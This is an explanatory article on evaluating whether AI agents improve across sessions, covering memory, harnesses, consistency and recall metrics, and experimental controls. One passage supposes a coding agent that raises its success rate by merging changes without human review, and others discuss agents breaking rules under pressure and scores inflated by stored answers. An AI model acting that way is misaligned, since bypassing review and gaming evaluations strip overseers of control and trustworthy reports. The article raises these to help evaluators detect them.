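# Evaluating whether an AI agent's reasoning improves over repeated sessions

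## What can change between an agent's sessions

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps with tools. It can search files, run programs, read the results and choose a next step. Many agents also keep notes, rules or saved procedures from one session to the next, and sometimes changes to the model itself. Such an agent might reason better in its hundredth session than in its first, or it might have changed in many other ways and reason exactly as it did before. Telling these two cases apart requires some vocabulary.

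### A coding agent on Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a company uses a coding agent on the same software every working day. On Monday a programmer asks it to fix a fault in the billing code. The agent searches the code, edits two files and runs the tests, which fail. The programmer explains that the tests need a local database, the agent starts one, and the tests pass. On Tuesday the programmer asks for another fix in a new session. Unless Monday's explanation was recorded, the agent will probably run the tests without the database, and they will fail again.

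An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed while people use the model. It takes in text and produces text, and its context window is the text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory store and the control loop that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and adds the results to the context. A session is one bounded run of the agent, after which the harness clears the working context, the only place where Monday's explanation about the database existed. Terms vary somewhat between companies. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "session" to mean the permanent log of a run, which is kept outside the context window and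 is more commonly called a transcript.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a policy π with two components, the weights *θ* and the harness *c*. For a task *x*, the agent produces a run *y* drawn from the distribution π(*y* | *x*; *θ*, *c*). If *θ* and *c* are the same in session 100 as in session 1, the hundredth attempt at *x* comes from the same distribution as the first. The results may still differ because sampling is random, but the agent can improve only if *θ* or *c* changes. When the weights are frozen, the harness changes according to *c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ, *H*ₜ), where *H*ₜ is the experience collected so far and *f* is the procedure that uses it to update the harness.

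The material an agent works on can also change between sessions, and it is easy to mistake the effect for improvement in the agent. If an agent spends ninety-nine sessions adding tests and documentation to a codebase, the hundredth task will be easier for it, but it would also be easier for a fresh copy with no memory. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), therefore separates changes to the program under repair from changes to the agent that repairs it.

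### Routes from one session to the next

The most direct way to carry experience forward is to put past transcripts back into the context. This avoids losing details in a summary, but the context window is finite. Google's former flagship Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly 2 million tokens, about 25 novels according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and months of file contents and test output can exceed that. Harnesses therefore usually supply only part of the history. One of the ten configurations that *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares supplies only recent history, unsummarised. Anthropic's managed service keeps the full log outside the context and lets the model fetch parts of it, such as the few events before a particular moment.

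An agent's notes and summaries can also change between sessions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes two kinds of file that load at the start of every session. People write one kind, which contains build commands, conventions and standing rules. The agent writes the other, which covers the user's role and preferences, corrections and confirmed approaches, ongoing work and deadlines, and where to find outside information. The harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the agent's notes, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the detailed files when it needs them. A typical note records that the tests need a local database, which could prevent a failure in a later session. Most of the stored information is about a person and a project. Only the confirmed approaches resemble a method of working, and the agent leaves out debugging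 fixes on the grounds that it can derive them from the code.

Notes can also let a later session continue unfinished work. In an experiment described in Anthropic's article on harness design, one agent broke a product specification into a task list, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files so that the next session could continue. The main weakness of any such handover is that the notes may leave out something the next session needs. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, complained that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary of the earlier conversation did not include the reason for it.

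Unlike notes, rules and skills tell the agent what to do. "The tests failed on Monday because the database was off" is a summary of an episode. "Start the database before running the tests" is a rule, and a script that starts it and then runs the tests is a skill, a saved procedure the agent can call again. Designers choose how much evidence a rule needs. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, one configuration extracts rules from single episodes, and another activates a rule only after several episodes corroborate it. A skill is usually readable text or code, so a person can check what it contains. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), the check is whether the skill captures a reusable procedure or only collects fixes for tasks the agent has already seen. Some systems let the agent rewrite still more of the harness, including the controller code that runs it.

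An agent that takes notes while working has to judge what will matter before it knows what comes next. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes this as a central difficulty in memory design. One response is to review the notes between sessions. Anthropic introduced a feature that does this, called "dreaming", in May 2026 (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions and builds a new store from them, leaving the original intact.

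All of these routes change *c*. Changing *θ* is harder. Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues add that retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and that fine-tuning it on a handful of recent interactions erodes its general abilities. A common compromise, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. This works for modest updates but, according to Transformer, fails for large changes of skill. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts recent methods by whether they update the model's weights, an external memory, or both, and proposes a system that moves experience from memory into weights. Before deleting the stored version, the system compares the updated model without retrieval to the base model with retrieval.

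Finally, the vendor may replace the model. For the company in the example, this can be the largest change of the year, and it does not result from the agent's hundred sessions. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so they added context resets to the harness. When they put Claude Opus 4.5 into the same harness, the behaviour disappeared and the resets became useless. Stored instructions also remain after the model they were written for is replaced, and Claude Code includes an audit that looks for instructions written for older models. If a company plots its agent's success rate over a year, the line will therefore combine any effect of the notes with the effect of each new model.

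### Which of these count as learning

On a strict view, hardly any agents learn between sessions. Transformer argues that learning happens when a model updates its weights, and that an agent with a database of notes is like the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. Patel makes the argument with an analogy to saxophone lessons. Suppose a teacher sends each student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, because much of the skill is never put into words.

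Zhou and colleagues take a broader view, in which an agent evolves when it uses experience to update a reusable part of itself (a memory, a tool, the control code or the weights) and that update shapes later work. A note that no later session reads does not count, because "storage alone is insufficient". Anthropic defines "agent memory" more narrowly, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). The term covers what Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, and excludes weight changes, learning within a single conversation, and compaction (summarising old turns so that work can continue in a new context window). This definition is only of memory, and leaves open what else counts as learning.

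The broader view is more useful for judging agents because an observer can check both of its criteria, where a change came from and whether it reached later sessions. Transcripts, notes, rules, skills and reviewed memories qualify if they came from the agent's own earlier sessions and later sessions used them. So do weight updates trained on those sessions. A new model from the vendor does not qualify, even if it performs much better. Human-written instructions only partly qualify. Anthropic advises users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, and in that case the person has done most of the learning. Patel's objection still holds as a claim about how much text can convey. It is strongest for tacit skills and weaker for programming, which he himself calls very text-based.

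Agents that store experience go back at least to 2023. Reflexion had an agent write a short reflection on a failed attempt and read it before trying again, and Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working programs as skills and combined them into larger ones. The argument over whether such methods count as continual learning, meaning learning new things over time without losing old ones, began in June 2025 with Patel's essay. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed some months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected continued scaling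 to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without special effort. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, replied in effect that the laboratories' own spending was evidence against the optimists, because a model close to learning as people do would not need a purpose-built training environment for web browsers and another for Excel. By October 2026, Chen and colleagues had reported that three methods with frozen weights raised scores on most of their task streams, though they judged the agents "incomplete continual learners".

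### Four meanings of "getting better"

People in this dispute often conflate several kinds of improvement. The coding agent may remember more facts, such as which database the tests need. It may finish more tasks, fixing 70 faults in 100 instead of 60. It may finish the same tasks in fewer steps or with less help from the programmer. Or it may reason better, which means forming and testing hypotheses about a fault, choosing suitable methods, and drawing sound inferences about problems that its notes do not cover. An agent whose reasoning has improved would be more reliable than in its first session at listing the plausible causes of an unfamiliar fault and finding the experiment that distinguishes between them.

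The first three can all improve without any improvement in reasoning. Remembering one fact about the database can be enough for an agent to complete tasks it used to fail and to finish its sessions sooner. Reasoning can also improve while those three do not, if the tasks the agent fails depend on files it has no permission to open. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates part of the difference with the equation 2*x*² + 3*x* − 1 = 0. An agent with what the paper calls conversational recall retrieves the solutions it found last time, which help only with that equation. An agent that reuses experience retrieves the quadratic formula, which solves every quadratic equation. This is an advance over recall, but applying a stored formula to a problem that plainly calls for it takes only modest reasoning. A word problem in which the agent had to notice that a quadratic was involved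 would be a harder test. On its mathematics and science questions, *Evo-Memory* scores whether the final answer is correct, which is a measure of task success.

Definitions do not always distinguish the four. Zhou and colleagues require a self-evolving coding agent to improve in problem-solving capability, reliability or efficiency, so an agent that only became cheaper to run would meet their definition.

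What a company should do next with an agent depends on what has changed between sessions. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them, and recommends comparing it with an identical version whose memory is wiped between tasks. If the comparison shows a benefit that comes from remembered facts about the billing code, that benefit will shrink when the company rewrites the code or moves the agent to another project. If the benefit is lower cost, the company should account for it in its budget. Better reasoning, unlike a high success rate on familiar work, would be a reason to give the agent unfamiliar work and perhaps to check it less closely.

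A safety evaluator who tests an agent before release with an empty memory store examines the weights *θ* with the starting harness *c*₀, but customers will later run the same weights with *c*₁₀₀, the harness after a hundred sessions. If those sessions add only project facts and user preferences, the findings should carry over fairly well. If they improve reasoning on new problems, the deployed agent may be able to do things the tested one could not, and the evaluation will have understated the risk. Stored facts can also add risk, since a password or a working exploit extends what an agent can do without changing how it reasons. A consistency score showing that the agent still gives the same answers as on release day would not rule out better reasoning, because the agent could have become able to solve harder problems than the ones it was scored on.

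## Measures of consistency and recall, and what they leave out

An evaluator can check whether an agent has changed by comparing its present outputs, methods and self-descriptions with its old ones, which gives a score for behavioural consistency. The evaluator can also test recall by questioning the agent about earlier sessions. Neither approach can establish that the agent reasons better than it used to, because its reasoning could have improved, stagnated or decayed whether the score is high or low.

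### Five scores for remaining the same agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, set out to measure whether an agent stays "the same agent" over time. They define five scores, each running from 0 to 1:

- Identifiability is the share of fresh starts on which the agent gives the name and role that its prompt assigned to it.
- Continuity is recall within a single session. If step 1 gives the agent the ID 2934, a question at step 4 might ask for that number, and the score is the share of such questions the agent gets right.
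- Consistency is the share of answer pairs that agree when the evaluator asks one question in several wordings, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Name France's capital city."
- Persistence is the similarity of the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals from one session to the next.
- Recovery is how far corrective prompts bring the agent back to its original state after a misleading prompt has moved it away.

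Persistence bears most directly on an agent that works for months. At each of *D* sessions the evaluator asks the agent who it is and what it is trying to do, and records the answer as *F*ₜ. The score is

P = 1/(*D* − 1) × Σ max(0, 1 − *d*(*F*ₜ, *F*ₜ₊₁) / (*m* + ε)),

where the sum runs from *t* = 1 to *D* − 1, *d* is a distance between two texts, *m* is the largest distance between any two of the descriptions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

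This formula compares each session only with the next one and divides that difference by the largest difference between any two of the agent's sessions. Suppose an agent's self-description moves in the same direction by the same small amount every session. Over 100 sessions, each of the 99 steps is 1/99 of the distance between the first description and the last. The persistence score is therefore 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99, even if the last description has little in common with the first. With only two sessions, the single distance is also the largest, so identical descriptions score 1 and any appreciable difference scores close to 0.

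Perrier and Bennett tested the scores in five experiments on agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Consistency was 1.0 in four experiments and persistence was 1.0 in three, while identifiability was 0.0 in all five. The agents did not reliably state the name and role in their prompts, though Perrier and Bennett note that a looser matching rule might give a higher identifiability score. Persistence compares an agent's self-descriptions with one another, and identifiability compares them with the prompt, so an agent that gives the same wrong name in every session would score 1.0 on persistence and 0.0 on identifiability. Most of the perfect consistency scores came from experiments that put no strain on consistency. In the experiment designed to test it, which used paraphrased factual questions, the score was 0.0.

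The same work gives some evidence on whether these scores track performance. After the identity tests, each agent filled in a multi-stage plan while another model inserted irrelevant text, and GPT-4o-mini graded the result against an ideal plan. In the persistence experiment, the agent scored perfectly on persistence whether or not it could retrieve material from its previous session, but its plans were much better when it could not. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the plans, so the size of that difference may be unreliable. Perrier and Bennett leave learning over weeks or months to future studies.

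### An index of stability

*Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, a measure for longer periods and for systems in which several agents share the work. Conventional monitoring of machine-learning systems compares predictions with known outcomes, but Rath argues that such outcomes are often unavailable for agents. The index therefore relies mostly on comparing the agents' present behaviour with their past behaviour. It combines twelve measurements in four categories.

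| Category | Weight | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs; edit distance between reasoning chains; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Which tools the agents call, in what order, and with what settings |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed per handoff; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

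Each measurement runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect stability, and counts for a third of its category. An agent system's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath then computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and declares drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and regulatory compliance, with parameters meant to imitate GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. Systems with a low index completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable systems. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they do not show that a low index accompanies failure in deployed agents. Nor could a company use them to estimate how quickly its own agents will drift.

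A deeper problem is that Rath's definition of behavioural drift can include improvement. Rath describes drift in general as degradation, but the behavioural category covers "novel strategies or action patterns not present in initial interactions". Rath's example is a bad strategy, in which a compliance agent saves intermediate results in its chat history instead of its memory tool, which clogs its context. The same definition would cover a coding agent that has learned to reproduce a fault before trying to fix it.

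A change of method alone could push the index well below the threshold for drift. The reasoning-chain measurement has a weight of 0.10, and the three tool measurements have a combined weight of 0.25. If a new method reduced all four to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall from 1 to 0.65. Some components do reflect outcomes, since calibration compares confidence with accuracy and the rate of human intervention should fall as an agent makes fewer mistakes. But human intervention has a weight of only about 0.07, too little to offset a thorough change of method.

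Rath also proposes remedies based on the index. One adds examples from the baseline period to the agent's prompt, with more examples as drift increases. This reduced drift by 70.4% in the simulation. Another routes work away from drifting agents and resets them by clearing their accumulated context. These are sensible precautions when an agent has begun to misbehave, but if it has found a better way to work, they would push it back towards the worse one, and the reversal would score as an improvement on the index.

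### Consistency under identical conditions

A narrower question is whether an agent does the same thing each time it attempts the same task under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the 165 tasks in GAIA, which call for web browsing and work with files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. Their observed data cover task success, action sequences and cost, but not the quality of reasoning.

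Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency from *p*ₜ, the share of runs on which the agent solves task *t*. Each task scores (2*p*ₜ − 1)², and the overall figure is the average across tasks. An agent that solves a task on all five runs scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that fails on all five runs also scores 1. This suits a measure meant to separate predictability from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that always fails on the same known tasks is easier to debug and guard against than one that fails equally often but at random.

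Trajectory consistency measures how similar the agent's actions are across runs, in both their mix and their order. The mix is how often the agent takes each type of action, such as reading, editing or testing. Differences in order are measured by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Resource consistency falls as the spread in time, money or calls grows relative to the average. A data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request would score poorly.

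Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They chose similar kinds of actions each time but varied the order. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, which the paper attributes to larger models having more than one path to a solution. An agent that acquires new methods over its sessions might become less consistent for the same reason, so consistency should not be read as a sign of ability.

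### Three agents and 100 problems

An example shows what these measures can and cannot distinguish. Agents A, B and C each try to fix the same 100 programming bugs in session 1 and again in session 20. In session 1, they all use the same simple method of reading the error, guessing a fix and running the tests, and they all fix the same 60 bugs.

In session 20, A solves the same 60 faults in the same way. B now reads the error, lists possible causes, checks each cause and runs the tests. It solves its original 60 and 20 more. C now reads the error, searches its notes for a similar fault, copies the old fix and runs the tests. It solves only 40 of its original 60, because many of the faults resemble old ones only on the surface.

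An evaluator can compare methods by treating each step as one item in a sequence. Turning the old method into B's takes one substitution (listing causes replaces guessing) and one insertion (checking those causes). The edit distance is 2 and the longer sequence has four steps, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Turning the old method into C's also takes one substitution and one insertion, so C's similarity is 0.5 too.

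Comparing outcomes does no better. Suppose someone applies the outcome formula to the two sessions as if they were two runs of one agent, a use that Rabanser and colleagues do not propose. A has the same result on every fault and scores 1. B has the same result on 80 faults, with 60 solved twice and 20 failed twice. It solved the other 20 in only one of the two sessions, and each of those faults scores 0. C also has the same result on 80 faults, with 40 solved twice and 40 failed twice, and a different result on the other 20.

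| Agent | Solved, session 1 | Solved, session 20 | Similarity of method | Consistency of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both scores separate A from B and C but do not distinguish B from C. The edit distance between reasoning chains in Rath's index works the same way. B solves more faults because of its causal method, which the index counts as lost stability. A score based on self-descriptions might miss the change entirely, since all three agents could still describe themselves as careful software engineers.

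On real transcripts, B and C would seldom tie exactly, but the difference between their scores would depend on how far each new method is from the old one, which has no fixed relation to how well it works. C's copying might well look more like guessing than B's causal search does, and then the agent that got worse would have the higher stability score. Finer measures of similarity do not help, because they still measure only the distance between two behaviours. Measuring improvement also requires a standard for judging which behaviour is better.

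The number of faults solved, checked against an answer key, provides such a standard and distinguishes B from C. Reporting it alongside a consistency score solves this part of the problem, but the consistency score contributes nothing to the solution. Even B's rise from 60 to 80 doesn't show what caused the improvement. B might have stored solutions to these very faults, or its vendor might have replaced the model. To attribute the rise to stored experience, evaluators need to measure the gain, which is the agent's score minus the score of its memory-off copy on the same tasks.

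### How large a change has to be

Some of the difference between two sessions will be noise, whatever an evaluator measures. To estimate this noise, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, run the same model with the same stored material and instructions in two independent sessions. They call the difference replication variance. They then count a change in behaviour after a change of model as drift only if it is larger than the replication variance and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

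The researchers used 96 multiple-choice scenarios from 12 regulated fields. In each, an agent had to decide whether to follow a rule, sometimes under pressure from a deadline or a manager. The stored material consisted of a persona ("Rules are non-negotiable") and three memories in which the agent had resisted such pressure. The researchers tested three open-weight models with and without this material, for a total of 5,760 runs.

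Reloading the same model changed compliance by less than one percentage point in every case. Replacing GLM-5.3-Flash with Gemma 4 raised it from 93.8% to 97.1%, which counted as drift. The 2.5-point difference between Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also counted, though the lower end of its interval was only 0.1 points, with no correction for making several comparisons. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, which is within the range of ordinary reloading. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had almost no effect on the other two models.

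The threshold improves on scores that treat every difference as meaningful, and it would also work for comparing sessions. An evaluator could save a copy of the agent at session 1, run it twice to measure the ordinary variation, and compare session 20 with those runs. If the two runs solved 60 and 62 faults, a change of 20 would be well outside that variation. This would be true for both B and C, however, because Kang and colleagues test only the absolute size of a change. The move from GLM to Gemma therefore counts as drift even though the agent followed the rules more often afterwards. Because the benchmark has correct answers, their data show whether the agent got better or worse, but the test for drift does not use this information.

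Measuring variance across replications also doesn't reveal flaws in the test itself. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied a persistent research agent called Ada and at first found that its responses lost some of their characteristic variety as its context grew. Tanner had lengthened the context by repeating a single bureaucratic passage, and this repetition caused the loss. When Tanner varied the filler text, the effect disappeared in contexts of up to 150,000 tokens.

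### What should stay the same

Consistency measures are still useful because people who deploy an agent want some things about it to stay the same. These measures can show whether its values, commitments and permissions held while its methods improved. Suppose agent B solves 20 more faults partly because it has discovered that it can merge its changes without human review. Its success rate has risen, but so has the risk of leaving it alone with the code. Comparing B's respect for permissions in sessions 1 and 20 would reveal this problem, which a test of task success would miss.

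The reply succeeds if evaluators choose carefully what to hold constant. Rabanser and colleagues concede that trajectory consistency can conflict with exploration, and that training for consistency may make it harder for an agent to discover new strategies. They let users leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score when varied methods are useful. They also separately measure compliance with fixed constraints, such as a rule that the agent must verify a caller's identity before opening an account. B could change every step of its debugging method and still keep a perfect compliance score.

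Tests of commitments also have to examine what agents do. Before showing each agent a scenario, Kang and colleagues asked how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. In every run, a separate model rated the answer as a strong or absolute commitment to the rules. Under pressure, the agents with the standard persona and memories then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. An evaluator who relied on the stated commitments would have seen no difference between the models. The persistence score in *Agent Identity Evals* has the same weakness when it relies on the agent's own summary of its goals.

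Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, partly separate the changes an agent should make from those it should not. Their benchmark, PAI-Bench, puts an "identity contract" in a file that the agent loads at the start of every conversation. The contract covers the agent's name, origins, mission, order of values, and working habits, and the rules for changing any of these. Some of the 32 probes present an authorised change, and the agent earns credit for adopting it and keeping to it in later conversations. Others present an unauthorised change, which it should refuse.

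This is closer to what a company needs than a score that rewards sameness alone, but the tests have limits. Authorised changes arrive in system messages and unauthorised ones in user messages, so an agent could score well by obeying only system messages, without understanding who holds authority. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra graded the same 768 answers, they gave identical grades to 48.3% of them, and Claude's average was 12.5 percentage points lower. A company that switched from one judge to the other would see a large change in scores even if the agent had not changed. Zhao and Zhao compare separately installed agents and have not yet followed one agent through a change of model or a long period of use.

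Beliefs need the same treatment as rules. Suppose an agent recommends a software library in session 3, reads in session 9 that the library has a serious security flaw, and recommends a different one in session 10. A similarity score would penalize the change, even though repeating the old advice would have been a failure to learn. If the agent had switched only because a user kept insisting, the same change would be undesirable drift. BeliefShift, a 2026 benchmark that tracks beliefs across conversations over many sessions, scores revision in response to evidence separately from consistency over time.

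No formula can determine from the agent's recommendations in sessions 3 and 10 alone whether the change between them was warranted. With a record of what happened in between, an evaluator can assess whether the agent changed its answer when it had reason to and kept it when it did not. Doing both reliably is part of good reasoning, but showing that an agent has improved at this requires comparable cases from early and late sessions and a way to rule out that the agent merely stored the right answers.

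### What recall tests add

Recall tests have correct answers, so they avoid one weakness of consistency scores. A higher recall score is better, and an agent that rises from 60% to 80% has improved at something, but it is unclear what. AgingBench, a test of decline over long use, keeps factual scores of this kind separate from behavioural ones.

Two benchmarks have become common reference points. LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues released in 2024, consists of long conversations between two speakers over as many as 35 sessions. A model answers questions about what they said, including when events happened and how remarks from different sessions relate. LongMemEval, which Wu and colleagues published the same year, has 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. The assistant has to find single facts, combine information from several sessions, work out the order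 of events, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, and decline to answer when the history contains no answer.

These tests require inference as well as lookup. If a user mentions moving house in March and starting a job two months later, the assistant has to work out that the job started in May. A high score shows some ability to reason about a record. But the benchmark supplies that record and doesn't draw on the agent's past work. An agent with a complete log and a good search tool could answer equally well in its first week of use and its fiftieth. If its score did rise, the most likely explanation would be a better search tool or a better model.

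Comparing the agent with a memory-off copy on recall questions would show only that the memory store contains the facts and that the agent can find them. The copy would fail nearly every question, because the answers exist only in the earlier conversations. The agent would therefore score far higher than the copy even if its reasoning had not improved.

Recall can fall while an agent learns something useful. Suppose an agent has fixed twenty faults caused by databases that were not running. It might condense those episodes into one rule, to check all services before running the tests, and discard the details. It would then do worse on questions about what went wrong on a particular day, but better on a new project whose tests need a message queue, which none of the twenty episodes involved. A designer who optimised the memory store for recall questions would have kept the episodes and might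 never have extracted the rule.

PAI-Bench shows that an agent can recall a fact when asked for it and still fail to use it elsewhere. Zhao and Zhao gave each artificial identity a "parent", an earlier identity it descended from. When they asked directly for the parent's name, it appeared in 48 of 48 answers. When they asked the same agents to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from, it appeared in 1 of 48. Part of the gap came from the wording of the request. In a follow-up with eight identities, they explicitly asked for the agent's own name, its parent and its form of address for its collaborator, and all three appeared together in seven of eight descriptions, up from none. The agents could combine the facts but did not judge them relevant without a cue. Ordinary work seldom provides one. A programmer who asks for a fix to the billing code usually won't mention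 that Monday's discovery about the database might matter.

MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark, tests more directly whether agents can use what they remember. Its tasks come in linked series, and an agent needs its earlier actions and findings to complete later parts. The tasks cover web navigation, planning around people's preferences, searches that build on previous results, and formal reasoning in successive steps. Agents that scored near the maximum on LoCoMo did poorly on MemoryArena, so recall of a conversation did not reliably predict whether an agent could act on its own earlier work.

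That drop could have several causes. An agent may store the wrong details, fail to retrieve the right ones, or retrieve them and draw the wrong conclusion. The tasks may also be harder than answering questions about a conversation, even with perfect memory. To measure how much of the failure is due to memory, an evaluation would have to test the same agent with and without the necessary earlier results supplied directly.

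A good score on MemoryArena would still not show that an agent's reasoning had improved. The benchmark measures task success, and a later task can require only information from an earlier one, as when the choice of a hotel depends on the dates of a flight. An agent could succeed at such a task by recording the dates and using them correctly, without reasoning any better than it did at the start.

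## What comparison would show better reasoning

A company that has used a coding agent for a year can usually judge it only by the share of tasks it completed in each session. If that share has risen, the agent may be reasoning better, but it may also have received easier tasks, run on a newer model, stored the answers, spent more computation on each task, or faced a more lenient grader. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal assistants that keep memories between sessions, gives a similar list and adds changes to the prompt and random noise in the scoring. No single control rules out all of these explanations.

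### Rival explanations and their controls

Task difficulty is the simplest to deal with. The evaluator also gives every task to a copy of the agent with memory turned off, whose score will rise too if the later tasks are easier. Task order also matters, because an agent that takes notes will look better than it is if the most instructive faults happen to come first. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put four agents through the same 50 tasks in two orders, and the agent with the best average in one order had the worst in the other. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) averages its results over three shuffled orders.

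To rule out a model update as the cause of any improvement, the evaluator keeps the same version of the model and the harness for the whole study. A company that accesses its model through a provider's API may be unable to guarantee this, but it can still run the agent and the copy with memory turned off on the same day, so that any unannounced change affects both.

Neither of these controls deals with remembered answers. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a study by a company that sells agent memory, agents attempted the same 97 banking tasks four times. In one condition, an agent that failed a task then received the verified sequence of actions and could write a rule from it. With Claude Sonnet 5, this agent succeeded on 39.7% of attempts, compared with 24.8% for the agent without memory. The memory helped, but an agent that only looked up the solution on its second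 attempt would produce the same result. The control is to test on held-out tasks and check that their answers have not leaked into the agent's files. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) used scripts to search the starting files for the names of winning methods, tuned parameter values, and numbers precise enough to have come from an answer key.

A difference in computation between the two copies is easy to overlook. An agent with notes reads more text on each task and may take more steps, and some harnesses use further computation to review the notes between sessions. One control is to give both copies the same token limit per task. A stricter one is to give the memory-off copy as many extra tokens as the other copy used on its notes, for instance to make extra attempts. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) counts the tokens used to build a memory as well as those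 used to draw on it, which is the total this stricter control requires. An evaluator who suspects that a longer prompt alone changes the agent's behaviour can test this by loading equally long notes from an unrelated project.

Practice within a session is a related problem because an agent that runs many trials before submitting an answer can improve without using anything from earlier sessions. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which studies agents that write skills for simulated robots, separates the two kinds of improvement. Agents that could not practise within the session did about as well as those that could, although the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

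The last of the five is a change in the grader's standards. People's standards shift over a year, and a vendor may update a model used as a judge. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping every answer and grading them all at the end, in random order, with one judge who does not know which session or copy each came from. No judge is needed where a program can check the result. In all but one of the tasks that Tablan and colleagues used, a program compares a database's final state with the correct one.

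### Gain over the memory-off copy

With these controls in place, the basic measure is simple. For a task *t*, let *r*ₜ(on) be the agent's score with its stored experience and *r*ₜ(off) the score of its memory-off copy. The gain on that task is

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ(on) − *r*ₜ(off),

and the gain for a session is the average over its tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use this measure because whatever makes a task easy or hard for a system affects both terms.

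Subtracting the memory-off score works less well near the top of the scale. If the memory-off copy already solves 95% of the tasks, the gain cannot exceed 5 points, however much the agent has learned. Dividing the gain by the points still available (the maximum score minus the memory-off score) corrects for this. A rise from 60 to 65 is then 5 of 40 available points, or 12.5%, while a rise from 90 to 95 is 5 of 10, or 50%.

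The copy of the agent running without memory also has to start from the codebase as the agent found it that day. Otherwise, the measured gain could include the benefit of working in a tidier codebase.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* tests the effect of stored experience in two ways, which can give different results. The first compares the agent with a baseline agent that went through the same sessions but never stored anything. The second blocks the agent's access to its stored experience during the test. On the benchmark's trading tasks, a method called SkillBoost scored 1.597 points above the baseline on held-out episodes similar to its practice, and blocking its skills during held-out tests lowered its score by 1.238 points. Another method, SkillOpt, scored 0.763 points above the baseline on similar episodes, but blocking its skills made almost no difference, so its advantage may have come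 from some other part of the method. A company that ran only the first comparison would have credited the stored skills in both cases.

A positive gain shows that stored experience helped with one session's tasks, but not whether the agent is still improving, because the gain also depends on how closely those tasks resemble earlier ones. Session 40 might show a gain of 10 points because the agent returns to the billing code, and session 41 might show no gain because it works on something else. Measuring the trend requires using the same test across sessions.

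### Saved copies and a fixed test

A stronger design gives every stage of the agent's history the same test:

1. Before the first session, the evaluator sets aside a group of held-out tasks.
2. At intervals, the evaluator saves a copy of everything the agent has stored, including any changed weights.
3. At the end, the evaluator attaches each saved copy to a fresh agent with the same model and harness.
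4. Each of these agents attempts all the held-out tasks several times, without being able to write to its memory.

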